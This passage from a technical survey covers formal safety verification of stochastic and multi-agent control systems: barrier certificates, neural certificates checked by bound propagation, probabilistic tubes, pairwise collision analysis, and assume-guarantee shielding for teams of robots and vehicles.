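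| $V$ | $\mathcal{G}V$ | Bound on the chance of reaching 3 |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | $-x$ | 1/3 |
| $x^2$ | $-1.75x^2$ | 1/9 |
| $x^9$ | $0$ | 1/19,683 |
| $x^{10}$ | $+1.25x^{10}$ | none, because $V$ rises |

The bound from $x^9$ is exact because the expected value of the frozen $V$ stays at exactly 1 and every run ends either at 3, where $V$ is 19,683, or at zero, where $V$ is 0. The system is the same in every row, so someone who tried only $x^2$ would overestimate the risk by a factor of more than 2,000.

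*Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-like Conditions for Continuous-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (Xue, 2026) shows how a computer can search for better polynomials. In a similar example, the state starts between 0.7 and 0.9 and has to fall to 0.1 before it reaches 1. From the worst starting point, the true probability that it does so is 40.95 percent. Using polynomials of degree 4, the method proved a lower bound of 35 percent. Degree 6 raised the bound to 40 percent and degree 8 to 40.8 percent.

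Xue also proves that if the true probability exceeds the required one for every start state, some polynomial certificate can show it. This theorem requires noise that acts in every direction, which rules out a pendulum whose noise acts only on its velocity. The search for a certificate requires polynomial equations, which rules out a policy with tanh units.

### When the noise never fades

In the examples so far, the noise vanishes as the state approaches zero. Most machines are subject to noise everywhere, so the expected value of $V$ has to rise from its lowest point. A proof can instead allow an expected rise of at most $r$ per second and cover a limited time. The chance of failure within $T$ seconds is then at most $(a + rT)/b$.

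For $dX = -X\,dt + 0.1\,dW$ and $V = x^2$, the generator is $0.01 - 2x^2$, so $r = 0.01$. If the system starts at 0 and is unsafe when $|x| \ge 1$, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within ten seconds is at most 10 percent. The function $V = e^{50x^2}$ gives a much tighter bound of about $10^{-21}$, because it starts at 1, its expected value rises by at most 0.5 per second, and it is at least $e^{50}$ at the unsafe states.

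*Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles* (2026) uses the same approach in discrete time, with a permitted rise per step. *Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions* (Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan, 2019) obtains tighter bounds in continuous time by letting the permitted rise depend on the state.

For some systems, bounding the chance of failure over unlimited time can be reduced to bounding it over a finite time. *Unbounded-Time Safety Verification of Stochastic Differential Dynamics* (2020) uses one certificate to bound the chance of failing after time $T$ by a number that shrinks exponentially as $T$ grows, and a second to bound the chance of failing before $T$. In one example, a degree-8 certificate limited the chance of failure in the first 6 time units to 19.6 percent.

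### Training a network as the certificate

Neustroev and colleagues' paper, which appeared in December 2024, presents the first neural certificates with formal guarantees for continuous-time systems with random noise. The aim is to prove that the system reaches a target set without entering an unsafe state first, and then stays in the target. The certificate uses four levels, $\alpha_S < \beta_S < \alpha_R < \beta_R$, and has to meet six conditions:

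1. $V$ is never negative.
2. $V \le \alpha_R$ in every start state.
3. $V \ge \beta_R$ in every unsafe state.
4. Outside the target, wherever $V \le \beta_R$, the generator is below a negative threshold.
5. The target contains a region where $V \le \beta_S$.
6. Inside the target, wherever $V$ lies between $\alpha_S$ and $\beta_R$, the generator is also below a negative threshold.

The negative thresholds make $V$ fall in expectation, so runs cannot stay between the levels forever. By the argument above, the system reaches the target safely with probability at least $1 - \alpha_R/\beta_R$. The paper's corresponding bound for staying there is $1 - \alpha_S/\beta_S$. A guarantee of 90 percent thus requires the upper level to be ten times the lower one.

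The training loss adds up how far randomly sampled states violate the conditions. For example, an unsafe state with $V$ below $\beta_R$ adds the shortfall, and a state where the generator is above its threshold adds the excess. A further term keeps the weights small, which makes the network easier to verify. As printed, the term for the target penalises low values of $V$ there, although condition 5 requires them. This could hinder training, but it cannot make an invalid certificate pass a sound check.

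For a 90 percent guarantee, training uses $\alpha_R = 1$ and $\beta_R = 40$ instead of 10. If training succeeds completely, the true ratio gives 97.5 percent, so the proof can still establish 90 percent with somewhat imprecise bounds.

### Checking the cells

The verifier divides the state space into boxes and uses bound propagation to find the lowest and highest values of $V$ in each. It divides the highest value in any box that touches the start set by the lowest in any box that touches the unsafe set, which gives a ratio that the analysis can guarantee. It then computes an upper bound on the generator in each box between the relevant levels. If the bound is not negative, the verifier halves the box along every variable and tries again, up to a fixed number of times. If some boxes still fail, training continues.

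Neustroev and colleagues tested this on two systems, each with two state variables, and set the required probability at 90 percent for both reaching and staying. In the first, a neural policy with tanh units swings up a pendulum and balances it. The second, a bivariate *geometric Brownian motion*, has noise proportional to the state and uses a simple formula as its policy. The table gives averages over five training runs on a laptop.

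| | Pendulum | Geometric Brownian motion |
|---|---|---|
| Initial boxes | 160,000 | 40,000 |
| Time per verification | 14.9 s | 21.1 s |
| Verifications needed | 3.2 | 11.2 |

### What the check leaves open

The proof of the stay guarantee has a gap. It applies the bound $a/b$ from the moment $V$ falls to $\alpha_S$, which requires that $V$ does not rise in expectation from then on. Condition 6 does not cover states where $V$ is below $\alpha_S$. Noise can repeatedly push $V$ back up to $\alpha_S$, and each return is a new chance to escape. If the chance of escape is 10 percent at each return, the chance of still being in the target after 20 returns is 12 percent.

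The paper assumes that the noise vanishes at the equilibrium, but its pendulum has constant noise. Such a pendulum eventually leaves any bounded target with probability 1, so it cannot have a 90 percent chance of staying there forever. A guarantee for a limited time, with a permitted rise $r$, would be appropriate. The guarantee of reaching the target safely does not depend on this step.

That guarantee has a different gap because a run might leave the region that the analysis covers, as in the cart-pole problem of Vertovec and colleagues. The pendulum's unsafe states occupy only two corners of this region, so a complete check would require $V \ge \beta_R$ along the whole border. The printed rule for selecting boxes also omits boxes that lie partly above and partly below a level. A sound check has to include every box that overlaps the region where the generator condition applies.

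Anyone who reuses the method should also replace its formula for the generator, which omits the mixed second derivatives. The omission makes no difference in the two experiments, because each source of noise there affects only one variable. If one source affects two variables, the formula can be badly wrong. For example, if $dX = dW$ and $dY = dW$ with the same $W$, the function $V = (x+y)^2$ rises by 4 per second in expectation, but the formula gives 2.

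### Why more variables are hard

As with other grids, each added variable multiplies the number of boxes. At 200 intervals per variable, two variables give 40,000 boxes and six give 64 trillion. For large interconnected systems, *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* recommends building a certificate for the whole system from certificates for its parts.

Loose bounds on the generator require even smaller boxes. Neustroev and colleagues report that boxes often failed the first check, because the generator involves quadratic terms and its bounds are much looser than those on $V$.

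The earlier example shows how this conflicts with wanting a tight bound. For $V = x^8$, the drift contributes $-8x^8$ to the generator and the noise contributes $+7x^8$. If the analysis bounds these terms separately, it can prove that their sum is negative only in cells whose upper end is less than 1.7 percent above their lower end. Covering the states from 0.1 to 3 takes 204 such cells. For $V = x^2$, the terms are $-2x^2$ and $+0.25x^2$, and four cells are enough. The tighter bound of 1/6,561 therefore requires about 50 times as many cells as the bound of 1/9. For the exact certificate $x^9$, the two terms sum to zero, so this check can never verify it.

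### Policies with kinks and held actions

Neustroev and colleagues require a policy with continuous derivatives, which excludes rectified linear units. This may be stricter than necessary, because the generator depends on the policy's output but not on its derivatives, and Xue assumes only that the drift and noise have a Lipschitz constant in every bounded region. A network of rectified linear units usually meets that assumption. The certificate still needs second derivatives, so it has to use smooth units.

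Sample-and-hold control is a more serious problem, as it is for barrier functions without noise. *High-Probability Sampled-Data Stabilization of General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies the system $dX = (X + u)\,dt + X^2\,dW$. The policy $u = -\kappa X - X^3$, with $\kappa > 1$, stabilises this system if it acts at every instant. If the controller instead holds each action until the next decision, the state diverges with positive probability, however short the interval between decisions. Suppose noise pushes the state to 10 just before a decision. The cubic term is then −1,000, and holding it for a tenth of a second moves the state to about −90. The next cubic term is 729,000, and the swings keep growing. For any given start state, however, fast enough sampling makes the probability of stability as close to 1 as desired.

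To cover actions held between decisions, the certificate can depend on the state, the current action and the time since the last decision. Its expected value must not rise between decisions, and it must not jump upward when the action changes. The bound $a/b$ then holds as before. But the pendulum's certificate would have four variables instead of two, and at 400 intervals per variable, the number of initial boxes would increase from 160,000 to 25.6 billion.

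### Higher probabilities in discrete time

If safety only needs to be checked at the decision times, a discrete-time certificate removes the need for the generator. It mainly requires the expected value of $V$ at the next step to be lower than its present value. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to prove much higher probabilities.

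Proving a high probability of safety normally requires a steep certificate. For a guarantee of 99.9999 percent, $V$ has to rise from at most 1 in the start states to at least a million in the unsafe ones. The verifier checks one point in each cell and uses a Lipschitz constant to cover the rest of the cell, so a steep function needs tiny cells. Badings and colleagues train a network to represent the logarithm of $V$, which only has to rise from 0 to about 13.8. In one of their examples, this allows cells more than 60 times as wide in every dimension. They also compute tighter Lipschitz constants for the networks.

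| State variables | Problem | Highest probability proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | four problems | 99.9999% | 42 to 175 s on average |
| 3 | triple integrator | 99.9999% | 454 s on average |
| 3 | planar robot | 99.99% | 400 s on average |
| 4 | preliminary test | 99.99% | within 90 min in 5 of 10 runs |

These results require the noise to stay within fixed limits, so normally distributed noise must first be truncated. The training loop adjusts the policy along with the certificate, so the guarantee applies to the adjusted policy, not the one that reinforcement learning originally produced. Badings and colleagues still describe the number of state variables as a limitation.

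The logarithm would work in continuous time too. If $V = e^{U}$, the condition $\mathcal{G}V \le 0$ becomes

$$\mathcal{G}U + \tfrac12\,\big|g^{\top}\nabla U\big|^2 \le 0$$

In the earlier example, $U = 9\ln x$ rises from 0 at the start to only 9.9 at the unsafe boundary, where $x^9$ reaches 19,683.

### Shrinking the safe set

*Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube* (Liu, Jafarpour and Chen, 2025) bounds how far a noisy run $X_t$ is likely to stray from the noise-free run $x_t$ with the same start. If every noise-free run stays at least that far from the unsafe set, the noisy system is safe with the chosen probability. Any method for systems without random noise, including the flowpipes described earlier, can check this condition. The approach does not need a separate certificate for each safety problem. *Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems* (2024)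 uses the same idea in discrete time.

At any single time $t$, the distance is, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, no larger than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\,(e^{2ct} - 1)}{2c}\,\Big(\varepsilon_1 n + \varepsilon_2 \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\Big)}$$

Here $\sigma$ limits the strength of the noise, $n$ is the number of state variables, and $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are constants. The number $c$ limits how fast neighbouring noise-free runs move apart, and is negative if they move closer together. A bound that holds for the whole run is somewhat larger.

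For $dX = -X\,dt + 0.1\,dW$ over ten seconds, their whole-run formula gives a distance of 0.45 for a probability of 99.9 percent and 0.54 for 99.9999 percent. Reducing the permitted risk by a factor of a thousand therefore increases the distance by only about 20 percent. The distance also grows slowly with the number of variables, which appears only under the square root.

The factor $\sqrt{(e^{2ct}-1)/2c}$ depends strongly on $c$. After five seconds, it is 0.7 for $c = -1$ and 105 for $c = 1$. The same $c$ must hold throughout the state space with the policy in the loop, and a network whose output changes steeply can make it large. The noise must also be bounded in strength, which excludes noise that grows in proportion to the state.

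Liu and colleagues used the method to prove that a simplified vehicle with three state variables avoids three obstacles with 99.9 percent probability over periods of two and five seconds. Its controller was a hand-designed formula. The vehicle hit no obstacles in 5,000 simulated runs.

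## Several agents with known controllers

If ten warehouse robots run trained networks and the designers know the weights of all ten, they can calculate what each robot will do, so a proof need not allow for every possible behaviour. The difficulty is that the numbers of joint states and joint actions grow exponentially with the number of robots. If each robot has four state variables and each variable is divided into 10 intervals, the state space has $10^4$ cells for one robot and $10^{20}$ for five. Ten robots with three actions each have $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ combinations of actions at every step. *An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors* (El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León, 2021) studies a flag-collecting game that has about 15,000 states with one agent and about 820 million with three.

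The unsafe set also moves. Unlike a wall, another robot moves as its network directs, and the area to avoid around it moves with it. Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett (2024) point out in *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies* that, in an analysis that works backward from collisions, the set of positions from which one robot might collide would be the whole floor, because two robots could meet anywhere on it.

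### One large closed loop

The simplest approach is to put all the agents' states into one list and treat their networks as one wide network. Any method for a single closed loop then applies, but the computation soon becomes too large.

Gates, Newton and Gatsis (2023), in *Scalable Forward Reachability Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, compare this approach with one that analyses each agent separately. In their model, an agent's next state depends linearly on its own state, its action and the states of a few neighbours, and its network observes only those neighbours. Their method keeps one box of possible states for each agent and updates the boxes at every step:

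1. It combines the agent's box with the boxes of its neighbours.
2. It describes the agent's network by inequalities. For example, a rectified linear unit with input $s$ and output $z$ always satisfies $z \ge 0$, $z \ge s$ and $z(z - s) = 0$.
3. For each face of the agent's next box, it searches for the smallest limit that these inequalities can prove.

The third operation uses *semidefinite programming*, a type of optimisation that can handle such quadratic inequalities. The program looks for a weighted sum $q$ of expressions that are never negative, and for the smallest number $h$ such that

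$$q + \langle \delta, x_{\text{next}} \rangle - h \le 0$$

always holds. Because $q$ is never negative, the next state cannot extend beyond $h$ in direction $\delta$.

Gates and colleagues timed both approaches on a line of vehicles in which each vehicle follows the one in front.

| Vehicles | One at a time | One large loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 s | 4.0 s |
| 2 | 7.0 s | 75 s |
| 3 | 11.6 s | 563 s |
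| 4 | 14.2 s | 3,637 s |
| 5 | 20.8 s | 41,025 s |

Analyzing all five vehicles as one large loop took more than 11 hours and gave the same bounds as analyzing them separately. When each step starts from a box, the analysis already treats the vehicles' states as independent, so separating the vehicles loses no further precision. Dong and colleagues wrongly describe the 2023 method as merging all the agents into one representation, which is the slow approach it improves on.

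As in the two-car problem, boxes lose the relations between vehicles. Gates and colleagues reduce this loss by making the spacing to the vehicle in front a state variable, so the analysis doesn't have to subtract one uncertain position from another.

The method handled nine vehicles over five steps, or half a second of driving, and a power network with four areas over three one-second steps. It can also allow for inaccurate equations, and the vehicle experiments included errors of 1 percent. The neural networks were small, with two layers of 10 or 15 units, and had learned to imitate a conventional controller. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) covers networks with memory, which would add still more variables to the joint state.

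### Why overlapping sets may be a false alarm

A forward analysis can prove that two agents never collide by showing that their reachable sets never overlap. But the sets can overlap even if the agents always stay apart.

Dong and colleagues give an example in which one agent stands still and another drives around it, passing on the left from some start positions and on the right from others. The true reachable set may bend around the standing agent like a horseshoe. The forward analysis encloses this set in a convex shape, which cannot have dents or holes, so the shape also covers the standing agent. The analysis could not prove the pair safe, although no simulated run ended in a collision.

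A collision check can also raise false alarms if it ignores when each agent reaches a position. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) flew eight drones outdoors with conventional controllers. Each drone repeatedly calculated a box containing every position it could reach in the next four seconds and broadcast it to the others. A drone treated any box that overlapped its own as a possible collision. Because each box covers all four seconds, two drones that pass through the same point two seconds apart can trigger an alarm.

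Better calculations remove some of these alarms. In one example, two drones' boxes overlapped when each drone had 0.001 seconds to compute its box, but not when it had 0.05 seconds, although the drones' states were the same in both cases. The extra time was small compared with the complete check, which took about half a second, mostly for broadcasting. A forward analysis can also compare the agents' sets separately for each short time interval, but even then it ignores which states of the two agents can occur together.

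### Working backward from a collision

Dong and colleagues avoid these problems with an algorithm called ReBAR, which uses the position of one agent relative to the other:

$$p = (\text{position of agent } j) - (\text{position of agent } i)$$

The collision set $C$ is fixed in these coordinates. For two round robots, each with a radius of 0.5, Dong and colleagues define $C$ as the square where both coordinates of $p$ lie between −1 and 1.

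ReBAR then looks for every relative position from which the two networks could cause a collision one step later. For each direction $\delta$ in a fixed list, it solves a mixed-integer program:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & \langle \delta, p_t \rangle \\
\text{subject to}\quad & X_t \in \mathcal{X}, \quad X_{t+1} = F(X_t), \quad p_{t+1} \in C
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $X_t$ is the joint state, $\mathcal{X}$ is the region the analysis covers, and $F$ contains the networks and the equations of motion. Together, the minimum values define a polygon $P$ that contains every dangerous relative position.

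If $P$ lies entirely inside $C$, the agents can collide at the next step only if they are already colliding. Agents that start apart therefore never collide. For example, suppose two robots on a line collide when $|p| \le 1$, and each backs away from the other by a quarter of their distance at every step. The next relative position is $1.5p$, so they collide at the next step only if $|p| \le 0.67$. This range lies inside the collision set, so the robots are safe. If they instead approach each other by a quarter of their distance, the next relative position is $0.5p$, and they collide at the next step if $|p| \le 2$. Robots that are 1.5 apart would therefore collide at the next step.

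The proof assumes that the agents remain in the region $\mathcal{X}$, because the programs don't cover states outside it. A complete proof must also show that the agents remain there, just as a proof that uses a barrier function must check the region's border.

ReBAR proved that the agent driving around the standing one avoids it. Dong and colleagues then tested two moving agents whose networks had learned from a million examples to imitate *reciprocal velocity obstacles*, a conventional collision-avoidance algorithm, closely (with a mean squared error of 0.001). In 11 seconds, ReBAR found that collisions were possible, particularly when the second agent was to the lower right of the first, since the agents then had to cross paths to reach their goals. Simulations from such positions also produced collisions. The analysis allowed for errors of 0.5 in each measured position coordinate, as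 large as an agent's radius, so more accurate sensors might have made the same networks safer.

The polygon is useful even if it extends beyond the collision set. While the robots are running, a small linear program can check whether any relative position consistent with the current measurements lies inside the polygon. If none does, the next step is safe. This check took 1.4 milliseconds. To look further ahead, ReBAR can use the polygon as a new collision set and repeat the calculation, which Dong and colleagues did for five steps.

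### What the polygon leaves out

The polygon $P$ contains every relative position that leads to a collision for some location and speed in the region. For machines with momentum, this makes it hard to keep $P$ inside $C$. Two vehicles just outside collision range and closing fast will crash whatever their networks do, so $P$ must extend beyond $C$. Such machines need an invariant that depends on speed, such as requiring the gap to exceed the stopping distance.

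Like other fixed-step methods, ReBAR can miss a collision between steps. In the experiment with imitated collision avoidance, one step could take the agents from a relative position of (1.1, 0) to (0, 1.1), straight across a corner of the collision square. A larger square would cover such cases.

The equations of motion must be linear, and the networks must use rectified linear units or similar activation functions. Akinwande and colleagues' backward method handles nonlinear equations, but their work does not address moving obstacles controlled by their own networks.

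### When a third agent matters

For larger teams, Dong and colleagues run ReBAR on every pair of agents. When the networks had two layers of 20 units, each pair took between 200 and 322 seconds, depending on the size of the team. Checking all 45 pairs in a ten-agent team one after another would take about four hours, but separate computers can check them at the same time.

These experiments measured computing time and did not prove that the teams were safe. Dong and colleagues had not trained the agents to avoid each other, and the analysis of the ten-agent team found unsafe regions.

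The whole team is safe if every pair of agents passes its check and each check allows for the influence of the other agents. Suppose two robots usually pass each other with 1.5 metres between their centres, and a distance of less than 1 metre is a collision. A third robot approaches on the outer side of the first, and the first robot's network steers it 0.6 metres away from the third and towards the second. The distance between the first two robots falls to 0.9 metres and they collide, which a check of those two alone would have missed.

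ReBAR's program avoids the mistake because it searches over the joint state $X_t$ of all the agents. If the first robot's network observes the third robot, the third robot's position is a variable in the program, and the solver covers every position in the region. The result holds wherever the third robot is, so the program can leave out that robot's network and still contains only two networks, though their inputs grow with the number of robots.

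The drawback is that the program includes impossible positions, such as the third robot standing on top of the first. The analysis can safely exclude positions in which any two agents have already collided if it proves all the pairs safe together. At each step, it then only has to show that no pair collides next, given that none has collided so far. Excluding these positions requires more integer variables, because a position outside a square may be to its left, to its right, above it or below it.

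A check of two agents that leaves out the others is enough only if the others cannot affect the pair, through the networks or physically. For example, the networks might ignore everything beyond a certain distance, and a separate proof might show that no third agent ever comes within that distance. Drones can also disturb each other through the air they push down, even if each drone's network ignores the other drones.

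Pairwise checks also work only if the safety property concerns pairs of agents. If a bridge can carry two trucks but not three, every pair of trucks passes the check, but the bridge can still collapse when three trucks are on it.

### Local rules that allow a crash

Checking each agent by itself would need even less computation than checking pairs. In many teams, each agent acts only on its own observations, an arrangement called *decentralised execution*. Marzari and colleagues say that such a team commits a violation when at least one of its members does. Under this definition, a verifier can check the agents independently and in parallel, and the team is as safe as its least safe member. But they also ask when such checks are enough to guarantee the team's safety.

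Separate proofs about each network are not enough when two vehicles arrive at a narrow junction at the same moment. Suppose a verifier has proved that each network obeys the rule "enter only if the junction is empty". Both vehicles see an empty junction, enter it and crash, even though neither network has broken its rule.

The vehicles are safe unless both go, so whether one vehicle's action is safe depends on what the other does. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) analyses a small example with this structure. If each agent may take only actions that are safe whatever the other does, both have to wait forever. If each may take any action that is safe in some combination, both may go at once. Neither rule works, because neither decides which agent goes first.

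A better rule gives one vehicle priority. Assume that each vehicle can stop within one step, and use these two promises:

- Vehicle 1 enters only if the junction is empty.
- Vehicle 2 enters only if the junction is empty and vehicle 1 is too far away to enter during the coming step.

If one vehicle is in the junction, the other stays out. If the junction is empty and vehicle 1 is close enough to enter, vehicle 2 waits. If vehicle 1 is farther away, only vehicle 2 can enter. So if at most one vehicle is in the junction before a step, at most one is there after it. A network verifier can check each promise separately, and this argument then proves the property for the two vehicles together.

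### Promises in a fixed order

Proofs of this kind use *assume-guarantee reasoning*. The notation $\langle A \rangle\, C\, \langle G \rangle$ means that component $C$ keeps the promise $G$ as long as the assumption $A$ holds. For two components, the basic rule is

$$\langle \text{true} \rangle\, C_1\, \langle G_1 \rangle \quad\text{and}\quad \langle G_1 \rangle\, C_2\, \langle G_2 \rangle \quad\Longrightarrow\quad C_1 \text{ and } C_2 \text{ together keep } G_1 \text{ and } G_2$$

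The first component satisfies its guarantee without any assumptions. The second may rely on that guarantee, a third may rely on the first two guarantees, and so on.

*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) applies this rule to a line of ten cars. The front car drives at random, and the other nine choose an acceleration of −2, 0 or 2 m/s² every second. Each of these nine must stay less than 200 metres behind the car in front without hitting it.

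The proof fails if each car's only guarantee is to keep the right distance from the car in front. A car in the middle can be hit from behind, and in this model a crash stops both cars. The car that was hit can then no longer control its distance from the car ahead, whatever its policy does. The solution is to start with the rearmost car, which cannot be hit from behind, and prove that it will not hit the next car. The proof for the next car can then assume that it will not be hit from behind, and the same step repeats for each car up the line. Brorholt and colleagues note that people also drive on this assumption.

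The method uses each promise to calculate a shield, which here is a list of permitted actions for every state. Each shield needs only the speeds of two neighbouring cars and the distance between them. The cars face the same problem, so one shield works for all nine. Calculating it took 6.5 seconds.

Brorholt and colleagues tried to compute a single shield for a team of only three cars, but the calculation was less than 3 percent complete after 12 hours. To finish it, they had to reduce the maximum distance from 200 to 50 metres. The joint shield then took 78 minutes to compute, compared with 3 seconds for separate shields. But separate shields can forbid some joint behaviour that is safe, because each has to work without information about what the rest of the team is doing.

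These shields restrict a policy while it learns and runs. To check a finished network, a verifier would have to show that the network always chooses a permitted action. The shields come from a model with finitely many states and decisions one second apart, so a proof for real cars would also have to account for rounding each car's state to one in the model and for what happens between decisions.

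Assume-guarantee reasoning still requires someone to find suitable promises. Brorholt and colleagues call this an art, and *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) describes it as the main challenge of the method.

### Promises that depend on each other

Sometimes no order works because each agent has to rely on the others, and careless reasoning then becomes circular. Suppose each vehicle at the junction is guaranteed to stay out as long as the other does. If both enter, neither guarantee is violated, because each applies only while the other vehicle stays out. The two guarantees therefore do not prevent a crash.

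Induction over time avoids the circle. Each agent may assume that the others have kept their promises up to now, but not that they will keep them in the step it is trying to prove. The proof needs two facts:

1. Every promise holds at the start.
2. If all the promises $G_1, \dots, G_n$ hold up to step $k$, then every $G_i$ also holds at step $k+1$.

If any agent ever broke a promise, there would be a first step at which this happened. All the promises would have held before that step, so by the second fact they would also hold at that step, which is a contradiction.

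Adalat and colleagues automate this for models with finitely many states:

1. The algorithm selects one promise for each agent, such that together the promises imply the safety requirement for the team.
2. It adds a monitor to the model for each promise, which records whether the agent can still keep it.
3. It deletes every state in which an agent has broken its promise.
4. It looks for a list of actions for each agent such that every combination of listed actions leads only to states that remain. If a state has no such lists, the algorithm deletes it and checks the others again.
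5. When it can delete nothing more, it accepts the promises if the start state remains.

The remaining states form an invariant. As long as each agent chooses from its own list, the team stays in the invariant without communicating about the next action. Each agent must still be able to tell which list currently applies.

In one test problem, two agents stand on pressure plates to hold doors open while a third runs through. Until the runner reaches the goal, it must always be able to get back. The other two agents guarantee that they will stay on their plates until it does reach the goal. Without these guarantees, the runner could never safely enter a doorway, because the doors might close behind it.

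Although the agents act separately, the calculation still uses the joint state of the whole team and all the monitors. The method therefore solves the coordination problem but not the problem of size. Brorholt and colleagues avoid the joint model, but only when the promises have an order.

### Barrier functions for large teams

A barrier function could prove a team safe for unlimited time without following every agent's reachable set. *GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) trains one for large teams, together with a policy that relies only on local information. The barrier function uses a *graph neural network*, which combines information from however many neighbours an agent has, so the same network can serve every agent in a team of any size.

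The paper also proves that one such function is enough to guarantee the safety of a team of any size, provided the function meets the barrier conditions in every relevant state. Training does not ensure that it does. The paper calls the trained function a "candidate", and the high safety rates it reports are test results. Proving safety would require a verifier to check the conditions for every possible arrangement of neighbours.

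That would be a large task. If an agent has five neighbours and each of the six agents has four state variables, the conditions involve 24 variables. The barrier check for a single cart-pole, which has four variables, already needed about three million pieces.

### Restricting the team's actions in advance

Designers can find a safe plan in a simplified joint model before training, then let the agents learn only within that plan. This spares them from verifying the trained networks together, but the guarantee depends on the simplified model and on whether the agents keep to the plan.

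In the game that El Mqirmi and colleagues study, three agents collect flags in a building with surveillance cameras. The method works in three stages:

1. It groups states into abstract states. Two states may share a group only if they agree on the facts that matter, such as which flags the team has collected, and can lead to the same groups with the same probabilities. Abstract actions stand for whole sequences of moves, such as walking to another room.
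2. It generates joint plans for the abstract model, and a model checker calculates how likely each plan is to get an agent caught. For the safety requirements, it assumes that agents always pass the cameras in full view.
3. The agents learn in the full game, while a shield blocks any action that departs from the chosen plan and gives the agent a penalty.

The first agent had to have less than a 15 percent chance of capture, and the other two less than 30 percent each. The plans also had to meet requirements for reaching the goal and collecting flags. Only one of 1,000 plans met all the requirements. Under that plan, the three agents' calculated chances of capture were 0, 29.7 and 17.6 percent.

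After training, El Mqirmi and colleagues switched the shield off. The cameras caught the three agents in 0, 11.8 and 5.2 percent of test runs, well within the limits. Without the shield, however, nothing prevents a network from choosing a forbidden action in a state it rarely saw in training, although the researchers present their guarantee as covering both training and testing. Designers can either leave the shield on or use a verifier to show that the networks stay within the plan.

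*Reinforcement Learning with Quantitative Verification for Assured Multi-Agent Policies* (Riley, Calinescu and colleagues, 2021) applies a similar method to two simulated robots that patrol a nuclear plant. The robots must visit every room three times without draining their batteries or spending too long in a room with high radiation. The abstract model records only which room each robot is in, how often the team has visited each room, and the battery power and radiation risk of each route. A model checker finds a plan that meets the requirements. The plan gives each robot two rooms of its own and two that they share, and the robots then learn within this division of work.

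With these restrictions, the robots never exceeded the radiation limit in 200 training episodes, and they quickly learned to keep enough battery power. Robots that learned without restrictions needed more than 150 episodes before they could reliably complete the patrol, and their final policy still used too much battery power.

Riley and colleagues warn that the guarantee applies to the abstract model and may fail if that model leaves out something important. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Quantitatively Verified Constraints* (Riley, 2022) adds ways to reuse earlier learning when the first model proves inaccurate and to change the restrictions while the agents are running. The case studies include teams of two and three agents. The nuclear plant model does not record where the robots are within a room or hallway, so even a correct proof about visits, batteries and radiation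 would not rule out a collision between robots.

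## Agents that are unknown, strategic or have memory

A human or another company's software may be driving the car in front, so the designers of the car behind usually cannot inspect the front car's policy. Their safety proof therefore needs an assumption about what the front car will do, and the result may depend on this assumption as much as on their own car's policy.

### Modelling the car in front

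Suppose two cars travel at 28 metres per second. Half a second after the lead car starts to brake, the rear car's policy brakes at 6 m/s², the most its brakes allow. The rear car covers 14 metres before it brakes and 65.3 metres while braking, so it needs 79.3 metres to stop.

The most cautious model of the lead car allows any physically possible motion, including stopping almost at once when it hits a fallen tree, so the gap would have to be 79.3 metres. If the model assumes that the lead car can stop only by braking, up to a tyre limit of 10 m/s², the car still travels 39.2 metres before it stops, and a gap of 40.1 metres is enough.

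A less cautious model limits how the lead car can behave, for example by ruling out braking harder than 6 m/s². Another option is to assume that the lead driver is rational and has a known goal, such as stopping as smoothly as possible at a red light 100 metres ahead. The least cautious model treats the driver's behaviour as random, with probabilities taken from traffic records.

| Model of the lead car | Gap needed | Verdict for a gap of 20 m |
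|---|---|---|
| May stop dead | 79.3 m | unsafe |
| May brake at up to 10 m/s² | 40.1 m | unsafe |
| May brake at up to 6 m/s² | 14.0 m | safe |
| Stops smoothly at the light | 1.4 m | safe |
| Brakes harder than 6.6 m/s² in one stop out of 10,000 | depends on the accepted risk | crash in 0.01% of stops |

The earlier methods for bounded disturbances can handle the models in the first three rows. The rational model needs more care, since a driver who stages a crash for the insurance money is also rational and would brake as hard as possible. Under the random model, the risk accumulates with each stop, here to 9.5 percent over 1,000 stops. Its probabilities may also change once the policy is on the road. If drivers learn that a certain car always gives way, they may cut in front of it more often than the records suggest.

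### Can any policy guarantee safety?

A proof about a finished policy asks whether the policy is safe against every behaviour in the model. Before training, designers may want to know whether any policy could be. With $\sigma_1$ for the policy and $\sigma_2$ for the other agent's behaviour, the two questions are:

$$\text{for all } \sigma_2:\ (\sigma_1, \sigma_2) \text{ is safe} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{there is a } \sigma_1 \text{ such that for all } \sigma_2:\ (\sigma_1, \sigma_2) \text{ is safe}$$

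If the lead car can brake at 10 m/s², even a rear car that starts braking at the same instant needs a gap of 26.1 metres. So with a gap of 20 metres, no policy can guarantee safety, however much it is trained. With 30 metres, a policy that brakes immediately is safe, but the one that responds half a second late is not. With 45 metres, both are safe.

Answering the second question requires solving a game between the agents. A positive answer does not show that a particular trained network is safe. Checking that network does not require solving the game, because its policy is fixed and the analysis can treat the opponent's choices as disturbances.

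The agents in such a game may have to choose at the same time. Suppose a robot must pass an attacker on the left or the right while the attacker blocks one side. If the robot always takes the same side and the attacker knows which, the robot never gets past. If the robot picks a side at random with equal chance, it gets past half the time, whatever the attacker does. The best guarantee is then a probability, and the robot needs a random strategy to achieve it.

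### Games with neural perception

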